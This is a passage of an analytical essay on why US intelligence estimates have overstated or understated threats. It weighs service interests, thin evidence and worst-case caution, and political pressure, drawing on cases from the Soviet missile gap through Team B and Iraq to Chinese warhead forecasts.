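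If an expert adds 25 missiles to every report, a listener who knows this can correct for it by subtracting 25, but one who takes the report at face value will always plan for 25 too many. The experiment's instructions included the bias as a number, whereas real advisers rarely disclose their biases.

### When the listener does not know the bias

Suppose a listener hears "125 missiles" and thinks it equally likely that the expert is neutral or has added 25. The listener's best plan is then to prepare for 112 or 113, which is too many if the expert exaggerated and too few if the expert was neutral.

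*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) examines this problem in more depth for stock analysts. It found that any doubt about an analyst's incentives rules out full disclosure. Under certain conditions, honest analysts can convince investors of bad news about a company but never of good news, because an analyst with a stake in the share price would also report good news. The reverse applies to threats. If listeners suspect that a service profits from alarm, they can believe its calm reports but will discount its warnings. This makes them less likely to act on false alarms but more likely to miss real threats.

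A long record does not necessarily settle doubts about whether a service exaggerates threats. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) describes a dilemma in which citizens treat unchanging advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign that the expert knows little. Both reactions are recognizable in the missile-gap years. The Air Force's steady dissents made it look partisan, and Lyndon Johnson questioned the other agencies' lower 1960 forecasts.

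Another remedy is to ask a second expert. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) shows that this always helps if the two experts are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. When their biases are opposed, a debate with rebuttals can reveal the whole truth. Karakoç's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (2022) shows that one opinion can be better than two when the listener is unsure how biased the experts are. The value of having several intelligence branches therefore depends on whether their interests conflict.

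### The Air Force and its rivals

The Air Force's dissents appear to fit the theory well. In 1958 its intelligence chief objected to an estimate on disarmament, insisting that Moscow would accept limits on weapons only to further its "drive for world domination." In February 1960 the other agencies judged that the Soviet Union wanted its forces mainly to deter an attack, and the Air Force replied that conquest was just as likely a purpose. That December it dissented five times from one estimate and warned of a critical 24 months in which Moscow might force the United States to choose between war and backing down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but the Soviet Union, which had the weaker nuclear force, backed down. According to Garthoff, the Air Force's claim that Moscow was pursuing decisive superiority reappeared in most estimates on the subject for thirty years.

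In the 1970s, Air Force Intelligence also argued that a new Soviet medium bomber, the Backfire, had some ability to reach the United States. The CIA expected the Soviets to use it in Europe and Asia, and they deployed it there.

One would expect persistent alarm from a service protecting its budget, but officers who sincerely held a dark view of Soviet communism would have written much the same dissents. The alarm was also sometimes justified. In a mild dissent in 1966, the Air Force argued that Moscow was aiming for at least as many strategic weapons as the United States had, and the Soviets later reached that number. Around the same time, the Air Force's own forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low, which is hard to explain as a bid for funds.

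Other services made similar errors in their own fields. In the mid-1950s US estimates exaggerated the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet and the scale of Soviet aircraft carrier construction. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet armed forces had 3,624,000 men, while the US estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles of the CIA ordered a new study, and each American service submitted a count of its Soviet counterpart. The new total was even higher. CIA analysts then asked the services to justify their figures in detail. In many cases the services could not, and the agencies finally agreed that Khrushchev's number was about right.

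This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the services raised their figures just when an outsider questioned them. But Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, offers a more innocent explanation for much of the error. The Air Force had been counting aircraft and the Navy ships, and neither had paid much attention to crews. The Army knew there were about 175 Soviet divisions but not how many men were in them, and on average they had about half the strength analysts had assumed. The longer record also does not look like steady inflation. Soviet manpower rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell back to about 4 million. US estimates in the early and middle 1950s stayed between 4 and 4.5 million, so the services missed the peak, when an accurate figure would have been most alarming.

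An overestimate can even hurt the service that makes it. Enthoven's staff counted soldiers, tanks and guns instead of divisions and found that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, were roughly equal on the ground. Enthoven told American Heritage that the myth of overwhelming Soviet numbers had kept NATO's conventional forces weak, because people who thought the position was hopeless saw no point in paying to improve it.

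The interest theory can also explain why the Army and Navy gave lower and more accurate missile forecasts. The services were competing for the same money, and a lower forecast of Soviet missiles weakened the case for Air Force bombers and missiles. In Friedman's Cato Institute chapter, rivalry is supposed to work this way, with one service correcting another's exaggerations to protect its own share.

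The order of the forecasts is consistent with service interests but does not prove that those interests caused it. A large Soviet missile force would have helped the Navy justify its Polaris submarines, yet Navy analysts kept their figures low. Garthoff reports that for much of the period, the intelligence staffs of the State Department and the Joint Staff, which serves the Joint Chiefs, gave forecasts nearly as high as the Air Force's, although the State Department had no missile program to justify.

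Rivalry may also have become a weaker safeguard since then. Friedman notes that from the Kennedy administration on, each service has received about the same share of the defense budget every year, so it gains more by enlarging the total budget than by attacking another service's claims. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 then pushed the services to cooperate and discouraged open disputes. If all the services now benefit from a larger budget, they are biased in the same direction, and by Krishna and Morgan's result, a decision-maker learns little by asking more than one of them.

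### Vietnam, where the command wanted a smaller enemy

In 1967 the US command in Vietnam argued that the enemy was weaker than the CIA believed. CIA analysts working from captured documents put communist strength in South Vietnam at around 500,000, counting guerrillas, part-time village militia and political organizers. General William Westmoreland's command insisted on about 300,000. Much of the difference came from the militia, which the command wanted to leave out because many members were women, teenagers or old men who had few weapons and never left their villages. The CIA answered that the militia helped lay the mines and booby traps that were killing American soldiers.

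There was a reasonable argument for treating the militia separately, but the command also wanted to avoid bad press. It had spent months projecting an image of success, and in August Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that reporters would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher total. The CIA gave way in September. The agencies' November estimate left the militia out of the military total and gave no number for them.

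The command preferred the lower figure, which contradicts the view that services always overstate threats to get more resources. A bigger enemy would have supported Westmoreland's request that spring for as many as 200,000 more troops. But his strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, and a count of 500,000 would have suggested that it was failing. The command seems to have cared more about its reputation than about its request for troops.

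That preserves the idea that interests shape estimates but makes it harder to test, because anyone who can choose the relevant interest afterwards can explain a high, low or correct number. Friedman's version is easier to test because it predicts that a service will not promote a threat that calls for a different way of fighting. Village militia were such a threat for an army built to fight regular units. Enthoven recalled that Westmoreland saw no need for rigorous analysis of which operations worked, and compared him to a surgeon who would rather not know the results.

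Some of the pressure may have come from political leaders. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argues that President Johnson's administration first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and later manipulated it to support a controversial war. He compared this with cases from the Nixon and Ford years and the run-up to the Iraq war, and found that leaders' domestic political needs explained such manipulation better than organizational causes did. Because he studied why leaders interfere with intelligence, his findings leave open what a service will do when nobody interferes.

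### The Defense Intelligence Agency as a remedy

McNamara created the DIA in 1961, the year the missile gap was discredited. The services' conflicting missile forecasts helped make the case for a central military intelligence agency, but the official reasons were mostly about efficiency. The Army, Navy and Air Force were duplicating one another's intelligence work, and McNamara wanted a single organization to manage that work and give him one military view.

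If the DIA had been meant mainly to curb service bias, it would probably have been set up differently. The services kept their own intelligence branches and could still dissent from national estimates. The DIA reported to McNamara through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who were the heads of the services. Its director is a general or admiral, and many of its staff have been officers on loan who depend on their own service for promotion. McNamara had a more direct check through Enthoven, who got his civilian analysts cleared to study the underlying intelligence themselves instead of relying on any agency's summary.

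The DIA did not always side with the services. In 1970 and 1971 the agencies disagreed about 120 Soviet missiles that could reach the United States but seemed to be aimed at targets closer to the Soviet Union. Garthoff records that the DIA firmly agreed with the CIA that the missiles were mainly for regional use, while others thought they were intercontinental weapons or could serve either purpose.

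The DIA later sided with the services on the larger question of Soviet aims. The 1979 estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, issued in March 1980, described the two sides as roughly equal and deterred from attacking each other. The DIA and all the services dissented from the main volume as a whole. They thought Soviet leaders might already believe that they had nuclear superiority, and that this lead would grow. The December 1980 estimate repeated an older split over whether Moscow thought it could fight and win a nuclear war, and the military intelligence services took the more alarming position.

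In 1980 the United States had about 9,200 operational strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 6,000. The dissent was about what Soviet leaders believed, so these figures do not quite refute it, but Garthoff found no evidence that those leaders ever thought they could win. The DIA may have reached its view independently, but if it shared the services' leanings, the president could learn very little from its agreement with them.

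## The view that errors come from thin evidence and caution

Honest analysts with nothing to gain from exaggeration could have made many of the same mistakes. They knew little about Soviet plans, filled the gaps by assuming the Soviets shared their own side's priorities, and feared missing a real threat far more than raising a false alarm. Garthoff blames the missile-gap overestimates mainly on missing information and a preference for worst-case assumptions. He makes an exception for the Air Force, which he thinks also misread the evidence it had.

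### Guessing what Moscow wanted

In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, CIA analysts credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, although it had no stockpile of ready weapons. In December the intelligence agencies wrote that "the possibility cannot be disregarded" that Moscow had already decided on general war. They could hardly have ruled it out, because they had no concrete intelligence on Soviet intentions. Another series of estimates, from 1946 to 1952, described the worst attack the Soviets could launch a year and a half or two years later, and the projected date kept moving back as the years passed. The Director of Naval Intelligence dissented in 1951, saying that Moscow was unlikely to choose general war in 1952. The agencies as a whole adopted that view the following January.

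Analysts who could not find out what Soviet leaders wanted tried to work out what they ought to want, and tended to attribute American priorities to them. In 1954, for example, the agencies forecast a huge Soviet tanker fleet. American planners gave priority to striking the enemy's homeland, so they assumed that Moscow would pay for the tankers to get its bombers to North America. Later, the Soviets deployed an air defense missile, the SA-5, whose high-altitude reach made little sense against the attacks American bomber crews planned to make. Some estimators, especially in the Air Force and the Defense Department, wrongly concluded that it must be meant to shoot down missiles. Garthoff points out that the Soviets also had to defend against other air forces in Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

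Projection of this kind can also lead analysts to underestimate a threat. American estimators thought of Europe and Asia as "peripheral" and were slow to see how many weapons Moscow would build for use there. In 1963, with most of the medium-range missiles already in place, they admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging. Soviet leaders did not regard NATO's nearby nuclear forces as peripheral.

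### When a small chance is enough

Estimators defended their caution by arguing that an underestimate could lead to disaster, while an overestimate would lead only to what Garthoff calls "over insurance." This reasoning is sound as a guide to action, and simple algebra shows its limits.

Let p be the probability that a threat is real. If leaders do nothing and the threat is real, they suffer a loss M, the cost of a miss. If they prepare and it is not real, they waste F, the cost of a false alarm. Preparing is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

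p > F / (F + M).

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, leaders should act once the probability of a threat passes 1/21, or about 5 percent. This means they should sometimes pay for protection against a threat that very probably doesn't exist.

This calculation does not justify reporting a higher p, because each decision has its own threshold and only an honest probability works for all of them. Suppose analysts put the chance of a large Soviet missile force at 8 percent, and a miss means a loss of 20. Dispersing bombers among more airfields wastes 1 if the threat is not real, so its threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent, and leaders should do it. A crash program to build missiles might waste 10, so its threshold is 10/30, or 33 percent, and leaders should hold off. If the analysts report 40 percent to make sure that the bombers disperse, leaders will start the crash program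 too.

Vague wording creates a similar problem. A possibility that "cannot be disregarded" might have a 1 percent or a 40 percent chance of happening, and a reader who acts only on risks above 5 percent needs to know which.

The same logic applies to numbers of weapons. If each launcher that planners fail to prepare for does 20 times as much harm as each one they prepare for needlessly, they should plan for a number that the real force has only about a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If analysts expect 100 launchers but see a 5 percent chance of more than 250, they should report both figures, and planners should prepare for 250.

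Giving both figures may not be enough if one of them gets all the attention. In a 1999 estimate of foreign missile threats, the agencies included both "most likely" projections and what countries "could" do. But they opened with the worst cases, as Greg Thielmann complained in an article for the Arms Control Association. The first was that Iran could test an intercontinental missile in the second half of the following decade, which it did not do.

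"Over insurance" can also do harm beyond the price of the weapons. Garthoff writes that estimators mostly treated Soviet plans as fixed and rarely considered that Moscow might be reacting to American forces. If preparing for a threat provokes the adversary into building more, a false alarm does more harm. Raising that harm from 1 to 5, with the harm from a miss still at 20, moves the threshold from about 5 percent to 20 percent.

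### Forecasts that were too low

If the agencies had built in that much caution, the Soviets should have exceeded their forecasts only about one time in twenty. But in several important cases, the Soviets exceeded them by a wide margin.

Medium bombers were one such case, and their number came to more than twice the forecast. The agencies repeatedly raised their forecast for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, from 250 launchers in 1960 to between 275 and 300 in June 1961, between 350 and 450 that September, and between 550 and 650 in July 1962. In March 1963, with about 600 launchers finished and 75 more under construction, they forecast 700 to 750, which proved correct.

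The agencies' largest underestimates were of intercontinental missiles, which they had overestimated a few years earlier. The table gives Garthoff's figures for launchers.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Agencies' range | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1975 | 500–1,000 | 1,601 |
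| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

The actual number exceeded the top of the range every time. The Air Force, which usually wanted higher figures, dissented from the 1964 forecast but suggested only 600 to 900. An agency trying not to underestimate a threat would not have made these errors.

Thin evidence only partly explains these errors. By then satellites could count silos, and the agencies' figures for the current year and the next year or two were accurate. But satellites could not show Soviet intentions, and the agencies assumed that Moscow wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent," for which a few hundred protected missiles would be enough. In 1964 they wrote, without dissent, that the Soviets would not try to match the total number of American missiles and bombers. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also mainly wanted to deter an attack and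 had already decided to build more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Projecting American behavior onto the Soviets, which usually misleads analysts, would have produced a better estimate in this case.

The agencies may also have overcorrected after the missile gap. *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, a secret CIA review of the record completed in April 1989, describes how the agencies cut their projections after satellites found few missiles. Garthoff included its summary in a collection of declassified documents. Analysts seem to have assumed that the Soviets had chosen to build few intercontinental missiles, when deployment had only been delayed. By then the Soviets had nearly finished deploying medium-range missiles and had solved the technical problems of their early intercontinental ones, so they were ready for a massive buildup.

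The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter made these low forecasts famous in two 1974 articles in *Foreign Policy*. He compared the Pentagon's published predictions with what the Soviets later deployed and argued that in the 1960s the predictions had mostly been too low. He also showed that the total number of American strategic weapons had been falling. He was answering the many critics of defense spending who believed that exaggerated estimates had driven an arms race.

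People still argue about what this proved. In the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of the figures in Wohlstetter's articles, defended the articles as an attempt to base policy on facts. Paul S. Warnke, whose grandfather was Wohlstetter's opponent in the original debate, replied that Wohlstetter had picked the measure that suited him, since estimates of missile numbers were too low but the Johnson and Nixon administrations had regularly overestimated Soviet progress on multiple warheads and accuracy.

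Garthoff's account supports half of that reply. The agencies expected the Soviets to put multiple warheads on their missiles sooner than the Soviets did. But they tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s, and overestimated it only from 1977 to 1980. Garthoff traces that overestimate to missile tests that had gone better than analysts expected, not to pressure from outside critics. Wohlstetter's evidence rules out the claim that American forecasts were always too high, but it cannot show that they were usually too low, because he stopped counting in the early 1970s, before the errors changed direction.

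### The CIA's review of its own record

The 1989 reviewers found that every annual estimate published from 1974 through 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their intercontinental forces. In 1975, for example, the agencies predicted that the Soviets would replace more than 90 percent of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but the Soviets replaced less than 60 percent. In 1985 the agencies predicted that virtually all Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles would be new within a decade. When the reviewers checked, more than a third of the decade had passed and about 10 percent of the missiles were new.

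They also looked at 17 weapons that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970. The predicted date was correct for six, too early for ten and too late for one. The worst error was for a new heavy bomber, which the agencies predicted in 1972 would enter service in 1978. It arrived in 1988, in very small numbers.

One can ask how likely such a lopsided record would be if analysts were equally prone to err in either direction. Setting aside the six correct dates leaves 11 errors, which under that assumption would behave like 11 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible sequences. Eleven of them contain exactly ten "early" results and one contains eleven, so the chance of ten or more is

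12 / 2,048 ≈ 0.6%.

Statisticians call this a sign test. Even if one also counts records that lopsided on the late side, the chance is only 1.2 percent.

However, the calculation treats the errors as independent, even though the same group of analysts made them about the same country. If the analysts all wrongly believed that Soviet industry would keep up the pace of the late 1960s, or that arms control would not slow Soviet programs, that one mistake would have made most of the dates too early. In the extreme case, where one mistaken belief caused all 11 errors, the chance that it would lean early was 50 percent. If three unrelated beliefs caused them, the chance that all three would lean early was one in eight. The run of high annual estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts carried much of each forecast over from the previous one.

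The reviewers did find shared assumptions. Analysts had used the rapid buildup of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment rates, but the Soviets never came close to that pace again. The agencies had failed to foresee that buildup and then expected it to repeat. The reviewers gave three reasons why the forecast dates were too early: the agencies had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, Moscow had slowed some programs to stay within arms control limits, and some weapons had run into serious technical problems. Technical problems would affect forecasts of almost any weapon, friendly or hostile, since programs finish late far more often than early.

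Caution does not explain the errors very well either. The agencies prepared low, moderate and high projections, which assumed different levels of Soviet effort. An analyst worried about underestimating the threat would raise the high projection and leave the low one alone. But all three overstated the pace of modernization, which suggests that analysts believed the Soviets were modernizing faster than they were. From 1978 through 1985, even the low end of their range for Soviet warheads exceeded the true number.

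Supporters of the interest theory could reply that the timing is suspicious. In 1973 William Colby, the director of the CIA, abolished the office that had drafted the national estimates and its review board, and replaced them with individual officers who had almost no staff. According to Garthoff, the DIA played a larger role from then on. The unbroken run of overestimates began the next year. The reorganization may have led to overestimates by giving the military's views more influence, but a shared memory of the 1960s underestimates would have had the same effect, and we cannot tell the two explanations apart from the dates alone.

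Two wrong assumptions can also cancel out. In the mid-1970s the agencies' forecasts of total warheads were about right because they expected the Soviets to field new missiles much too quickly but each submarine missile to carry only about half as many warheads as it did. A reader who checked only the total would have thought the analysts understood the Soviet program. The reviewers recommended that the agencies publish an evaluation of their past projections every year and compare the newest one with all those of the previous decade, because small annual corrections had hidden how long the forecasts had been wrong in the same direction.

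### Chinese warheads since 2020

The Pentagon's forecasts of China's nuclear force began with an underestimate. In 2020 it put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double over the following decade. In its latest annual report on China's military, dated December 23, 2025, it put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024" (Erickson 2025). The stockpile had roughly tripled in less than half that decade.

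Even the Pentagon's starting figure was probably too low. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives about 290 warheads for 2019. If the Pentagon had wanted to exaggerate the threat, it would hardly have started below outside estimates.

The forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 now looks less certain. The Pentagon acknowledged in the December 2025 report that production had slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) contrasted this with an estimated 100 new warheads a year since 2020. Outside estimates for 2026 are close to the Pentagon's figure for 2024. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 600 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) estimates about 620. SIPRI puts the increase during 2025 at no more than 20.

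To get from 620 warheads in January 2026 to 1,000, China would have to add 95 a year if "by 2030" means the start of that year, or 76 a year if it means the end. It would have about 720 at the end of 2030 if it added 20 a year, and about 1,120 if it went back to adding 100 a year.

The slowdown, like the pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958, has more than one plausible explanation. China may have hit a bottleneck, be nearing the size it wants, or be building the rest of the force first and adding warheads later. It has dug some 320 silos since 2020, and the Pentagon thought it had probably loaded more than 100 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). SIPRI reports hundreds of missiles in the silo fields by January 2026. Zhang also thinks that a shortage of bomb material limits China less than many analysts assume.

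Some American commentators expect the earlier underestimates to continue. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." Senator Tom Cotton inferred that China would move even faster than the Pentagon now predicts. The general's remark fits the 2020 forecast, but the senator's inference is riskier. American analysts reasoned in much the same way after missing the Soviet buildup of the 1960s, and they then overestimated Soviet modernization for more than a decade.

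The data in the Pentagon's report are also getting old. Schneider notes that, for the first time in a long time, the report gave no warhead count for the current year, 2025. The Federation of American Scientists found that the report's maps of missile bases dated from April 2024.

Zhang argues that the final size of China's force will depend heavily on which missile defenses and weapons for striking Chinese missiles the United States decides to build. If so, the Pentagon's forecast for 2030 is partly a forecast of American policy, and it would be more useful to officials if it gave two figures, one for each course they might take.

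## The view that political leaders and outside advocates drive the exaggeration

Presidents, candidates and advocates outside government can also gain when an enemy appears dangerous. A leader who has promised a war or a new weapon needs the public to believe in the threat used to justify it, and an intelligence agency is one of the most persuasive sources for that claim. If this explanation is right, some of the pressure for high estimates comes from the civilians who are supposed to restrain the military.

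The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann made this argument in the journal *International Security* in 2004. Democracies should be good at exposing false alarms because critics are free to challenge them. Kaufmann thought this had failed before the Iraq war because the White House could choose which secrets to release and the public tends to trust a president over critics who have not seen the evidence. In a 2009 book, Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall defined threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. That definition leaves out analysts who overstate a threat without meaning to.

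Benjamin Friedman's Cato Institute chapter adds a reason why American leaders exaggerate threats so often. Congress, committees and agencies can block a president's plans, and a sense of danger is one of the few things that get them to act together. Friedman thinks these warnings usually fail, which encourages leaders to make them more alarming.

Leaders can ignore intelligence they dislike, and trying to change it risks a scandal. Rovner calls such attempts politicization, and expects them when a leader has publicly committed to a policy and opponents are strong enough to defeat it or threaten the leader's career. An agency's disagreement then becomes dangerous because people assume that the agency knows things they do not. Leaders may respond directly, by demanding a different conclusion, or indirectly, by hinting at what they want or giving the work to people who already agree with them.

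### Kennedy's choice of figures in 1960

When agencies already disagree, a candidate can choose the more alarming estimate without pressuring anyone. In October 1960 Kennedy told NBC's *Meet the Press* that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. He had heard more reassuring testimony from Eisenhower's officials in open and closed hearings, but a study quoted by the Arms Control Association concluded that he chose to believe the Air Force. Greg Thielmann, writing for the Association, says it is hard to be sure of either party's motives, but notes that the high figures benefited both the Air Force and the Democrats.

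Kennedy's choice explains only part of the error, because a candidate who had quoted the agencies' joint August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 would still have exaggerated the threat more than fourfold.

### The paragraph that Laird wanted removed

In March 1969 President Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect American Minuteman missile silos. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told senators there was "no question" that the Soviet Union was seeking a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to destroy so much of the American force in a surprise attack that the United States could not retaliate effectively. The main evidence was a very large Soviet missile, the SS-9. A contractor, TRW, had found that the warheads from some SS-9 tests landed in a pattern resembling the layout of some Minuteman silos. The CIA thought the Soviets could not yet aim the warheads at separate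 targets, and doubted that they were planning a first strike.

The argument also depended on the SS-9's accuracy. The Pentagon assumed that by 1974 or 1975 half of the missile's warheads would land within 0.25 nautical miles of their targets, a figure taken from the newest American missile. The agencies estimated 0.5 to 0.75 nautical miles, and Rovner cites later analyses that put the distance at 0.72 to 1.06. A warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo falls roughly with the square of this distance, so the Pentagon overstated that power by a factor of (0.72 / 0.25)² ≈ 8 to (1.06 / 0.25)² ≈ 18.

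Senators opposed to Safeguard seized on the disagreement between the CIA and the Pentagon. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, set up a panel under one of his own staff to examine it, and repeatedly told intelligence officials that they were undermining the president. In August the agencies wrote in their draft annual estimate that Moscow was "highly unlikely" to try for a first-strike capability. An assistant to Laird asked Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, to remove the paragraph because it contradicted Laird's public position, and then Laird himself demanded that Helms remove it.

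Helms removed the paragraph. He later wrote that none of his analysts agreed with the Pentagon, but that he expected to lose the fight and did not want to ruin the CIA's standing over one of about sixty estimates a year. The State Department's intelligence chief restored the original judgment as a footnote.

By then the Senate had approved the first money for Safeguard, on August 6, after the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. The administration still needed votes for the later phases.

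Laird had some grounds for his view of the missile. The CIA had missed the large Soviet buildup of the 1960s, and American engineers had recently tested a missile whose warheads could strike separate targets. The Soviets fielded their own in 1975, about when the CIA had expected. Kissinger later said the CIA had persuaded him, but only after the Senate vote.

The services' interests explain this case poorly. The Joint Chiefs had earlier agreed to oppose any defense that covered silos but not cities, and the Air Force did not want Army interceptors guarding its missiles. Nixon and Kissinger wanted Safeguard partly as something to trade away in arms talks, and they needed the SS-9 to look frightening to get Congress to pay for the system.

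### Team B

In 1976 a group of outsiders got to write a rival estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had asked for one in August 1975, complaining that the intelligence agencies were too relaxed about those forces. The board's members included the physicist Edward Teller and John Foster, who had promoted the alarming view of the SS-9 at the Pentagon. William Colby, then director of the CIA, objected, and President Ford shelved the idea. Ronald Reagan then challenged Ford for the Republican nomination and attacked détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow. By mid-May Reagan led by 468 committed delegates to 318. On May 26 Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the rival estimate.

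One panel studied Soviet air defenses and another missile accuracy. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet objectives and became famous as Team B. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, the main drafter of the Gaither report; Daniel Graham, a former director of the DIA; General John Vogt; Thomas Wolfe; William Van Cleave; and Paul Wolfowitz. Rovner describes all the outside experts as known hawks, chosen largely on the advisory board's advice.

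The panel worked from August to late October and had clearance to see the same classified evidence as the agencies' analysts. It cited little of that evidence and devoted much of its report to criticizing ten years of earlier estimates. It concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and might within ten years feel strong enough to challenge the West directly. The table compares some of its judgments with the outcomes Garthoff gives.

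| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | about 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | agencies wrong to expect a small program | none deployed |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | Soviets might upgrade it to intercontinental range | no upgrades |
| Mobile missile defense | Soviets would field it | they did not |
| Military spending | civilian economy would not hold it back | Moscow had just slowed it |

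Team B also overestimated the accuracy of two intercontinental missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, which made American silos look more vulnerable than they were. The agencies made the same kind of mistake for several years from 1977.

The panel's treatment of submarines had a different flaw: a lack of evidence could not lower its estimate. The panel had no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way to find submarines without listening for them, but it suggested that they might have done so unnoticed. Air Force Intelligence reasoned in much the same way in 1961, when it expected to find new missile sites to replace any suspected ones that proved false.

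Defenders of Team B point to the agencies' record in the 1960s. Albert Wohlstetter, whose articles helped inspire the exercise, checked 51 published Pentagon forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers made from 1962 to 1972. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the number the Soviets actually deployed, the middle exceeded it twice, and the high end exceeded it only nine times. Pipes attributed the underestimates to analysts who assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Nitze thought analysts felt guilty about the missile gap and preferred to err on the low side.

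Those underestimates were serious, and they were a good reason to ask for an outside review. But by 1976 the agencies had been overstating Soviet modernization for two years, so Team B was pushing them further in the wrong direction. The DIA and the armed services were already arguing for a more pessimistic view in their dissents. A panel with more varied opinions might have questioned both sides.

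Pipes maintained long afterwards that the panel had been right about Soviet nuclear strategy. Richard Betts, a political scientist, thought it was right about how Soviet officers planned to fight but wrong about whether Soviet leaders wanted a war or would risk one for political gain. The officers did plan to attack hard and seek every advantage if war came, and hardly anyone at the CIA denied this. But there was much more evidence that the leaders wanted to avoid war.

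Scholars also disagree about how much Team B changed. Rovner blames it for the overestimates that followed. Garthoff thinks its direct effect was small, and that new evidence explains why later estimates moved closer to its view. The overstatement of modernization began two years before Team B, so Team B can't have caused it. But the agencies' warhead forecasts first became badly inflated in 1978, which fits Rovner's account better.

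Ford seems to have allowed an attack on his own policy in order to calm his party's right wing, even though he still hoped to revive arms control after the election. Nobody has shown that he pressed analysts to adopt the panel's views.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995 the agencies judged that in the next 15 years no new country would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress who wanted a national missile defense distrusted this forecast, and Congress set up a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, to review the threat. In 1998 the commission reported that several emerging missile states could deploy intercontinental missiles within five years of deciding to build them, as the Arms Control Association recounts. It also warned that Washington might not notice the decision. That August North Korea fired a three-stage rocket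 over Japan, which made the report look prescient.

The commission was more balanced than Team B. Its members included Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime critic of missile defense, and they agreed unanimously. But they were describing what countries could do within five years, and supporters of missile defense often repeated this as a prediction. No new country had fielded such a missile by 2010, so the agencies' forecast held. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017. The commission's statement is harder to check, because outsiders rarely know when a government decided to build one.

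### Iraq in 2002

On August 26, 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies had not yet written a joint estimate on the subject. Senators asked for one in September, and analysts produced it in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted to authorize war. The analysts judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also thought Iraq was developing drones, probably to deliver biological agents.

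Three agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive program to acquire nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which employed the government's experts on enriching uranium, thought that some aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not meant for enrichment, though it agreed that the nuclear program had restarted. Air Force Intelligence argued that Iraq's new drone was so small that it was probably meant mainly for reconnaissance. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no proof that Iraq had built the drones to carry such weapons.

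The Air Force's dissent counts against the theory that military services always exaggerate. The Air Force had given the highest missile forecasts in 1960, but this time it took the less alarming view, while its civilian superiors were making the case for war. Someone who thinks services exaggerate out of self-interest could reply that a few small Iraqi drones would not have helped the Air Force justify buying anything. The Air Force also flew drones itself, so it knew better than most what a small one could carry.

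The administration released a public version of the estimate in October. The public version did not name the dissenting agencies, and it left out the Air Force's objection. This supports Kaufmann's point about control over secrets, because a reader outside government could not have known that the Pentagon's own drone experts disagreed.

It is less clear that political pressure changed the secret estimate. According to Rovner, a Senate committee found that analysts were strongly inclined to believe Iraq had the weapons and sometimes treated several reports from one source as independent confirmation. The committee and a later presidential commission both said they found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments. Analysts also remembered underestimating how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. But an analyst who has heard the vice president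 say "no doubt" can tell which conclusion would be welcome without being given an order, and an inquiry that looks for orders will miss that kind of influence.

### The removals of 2025

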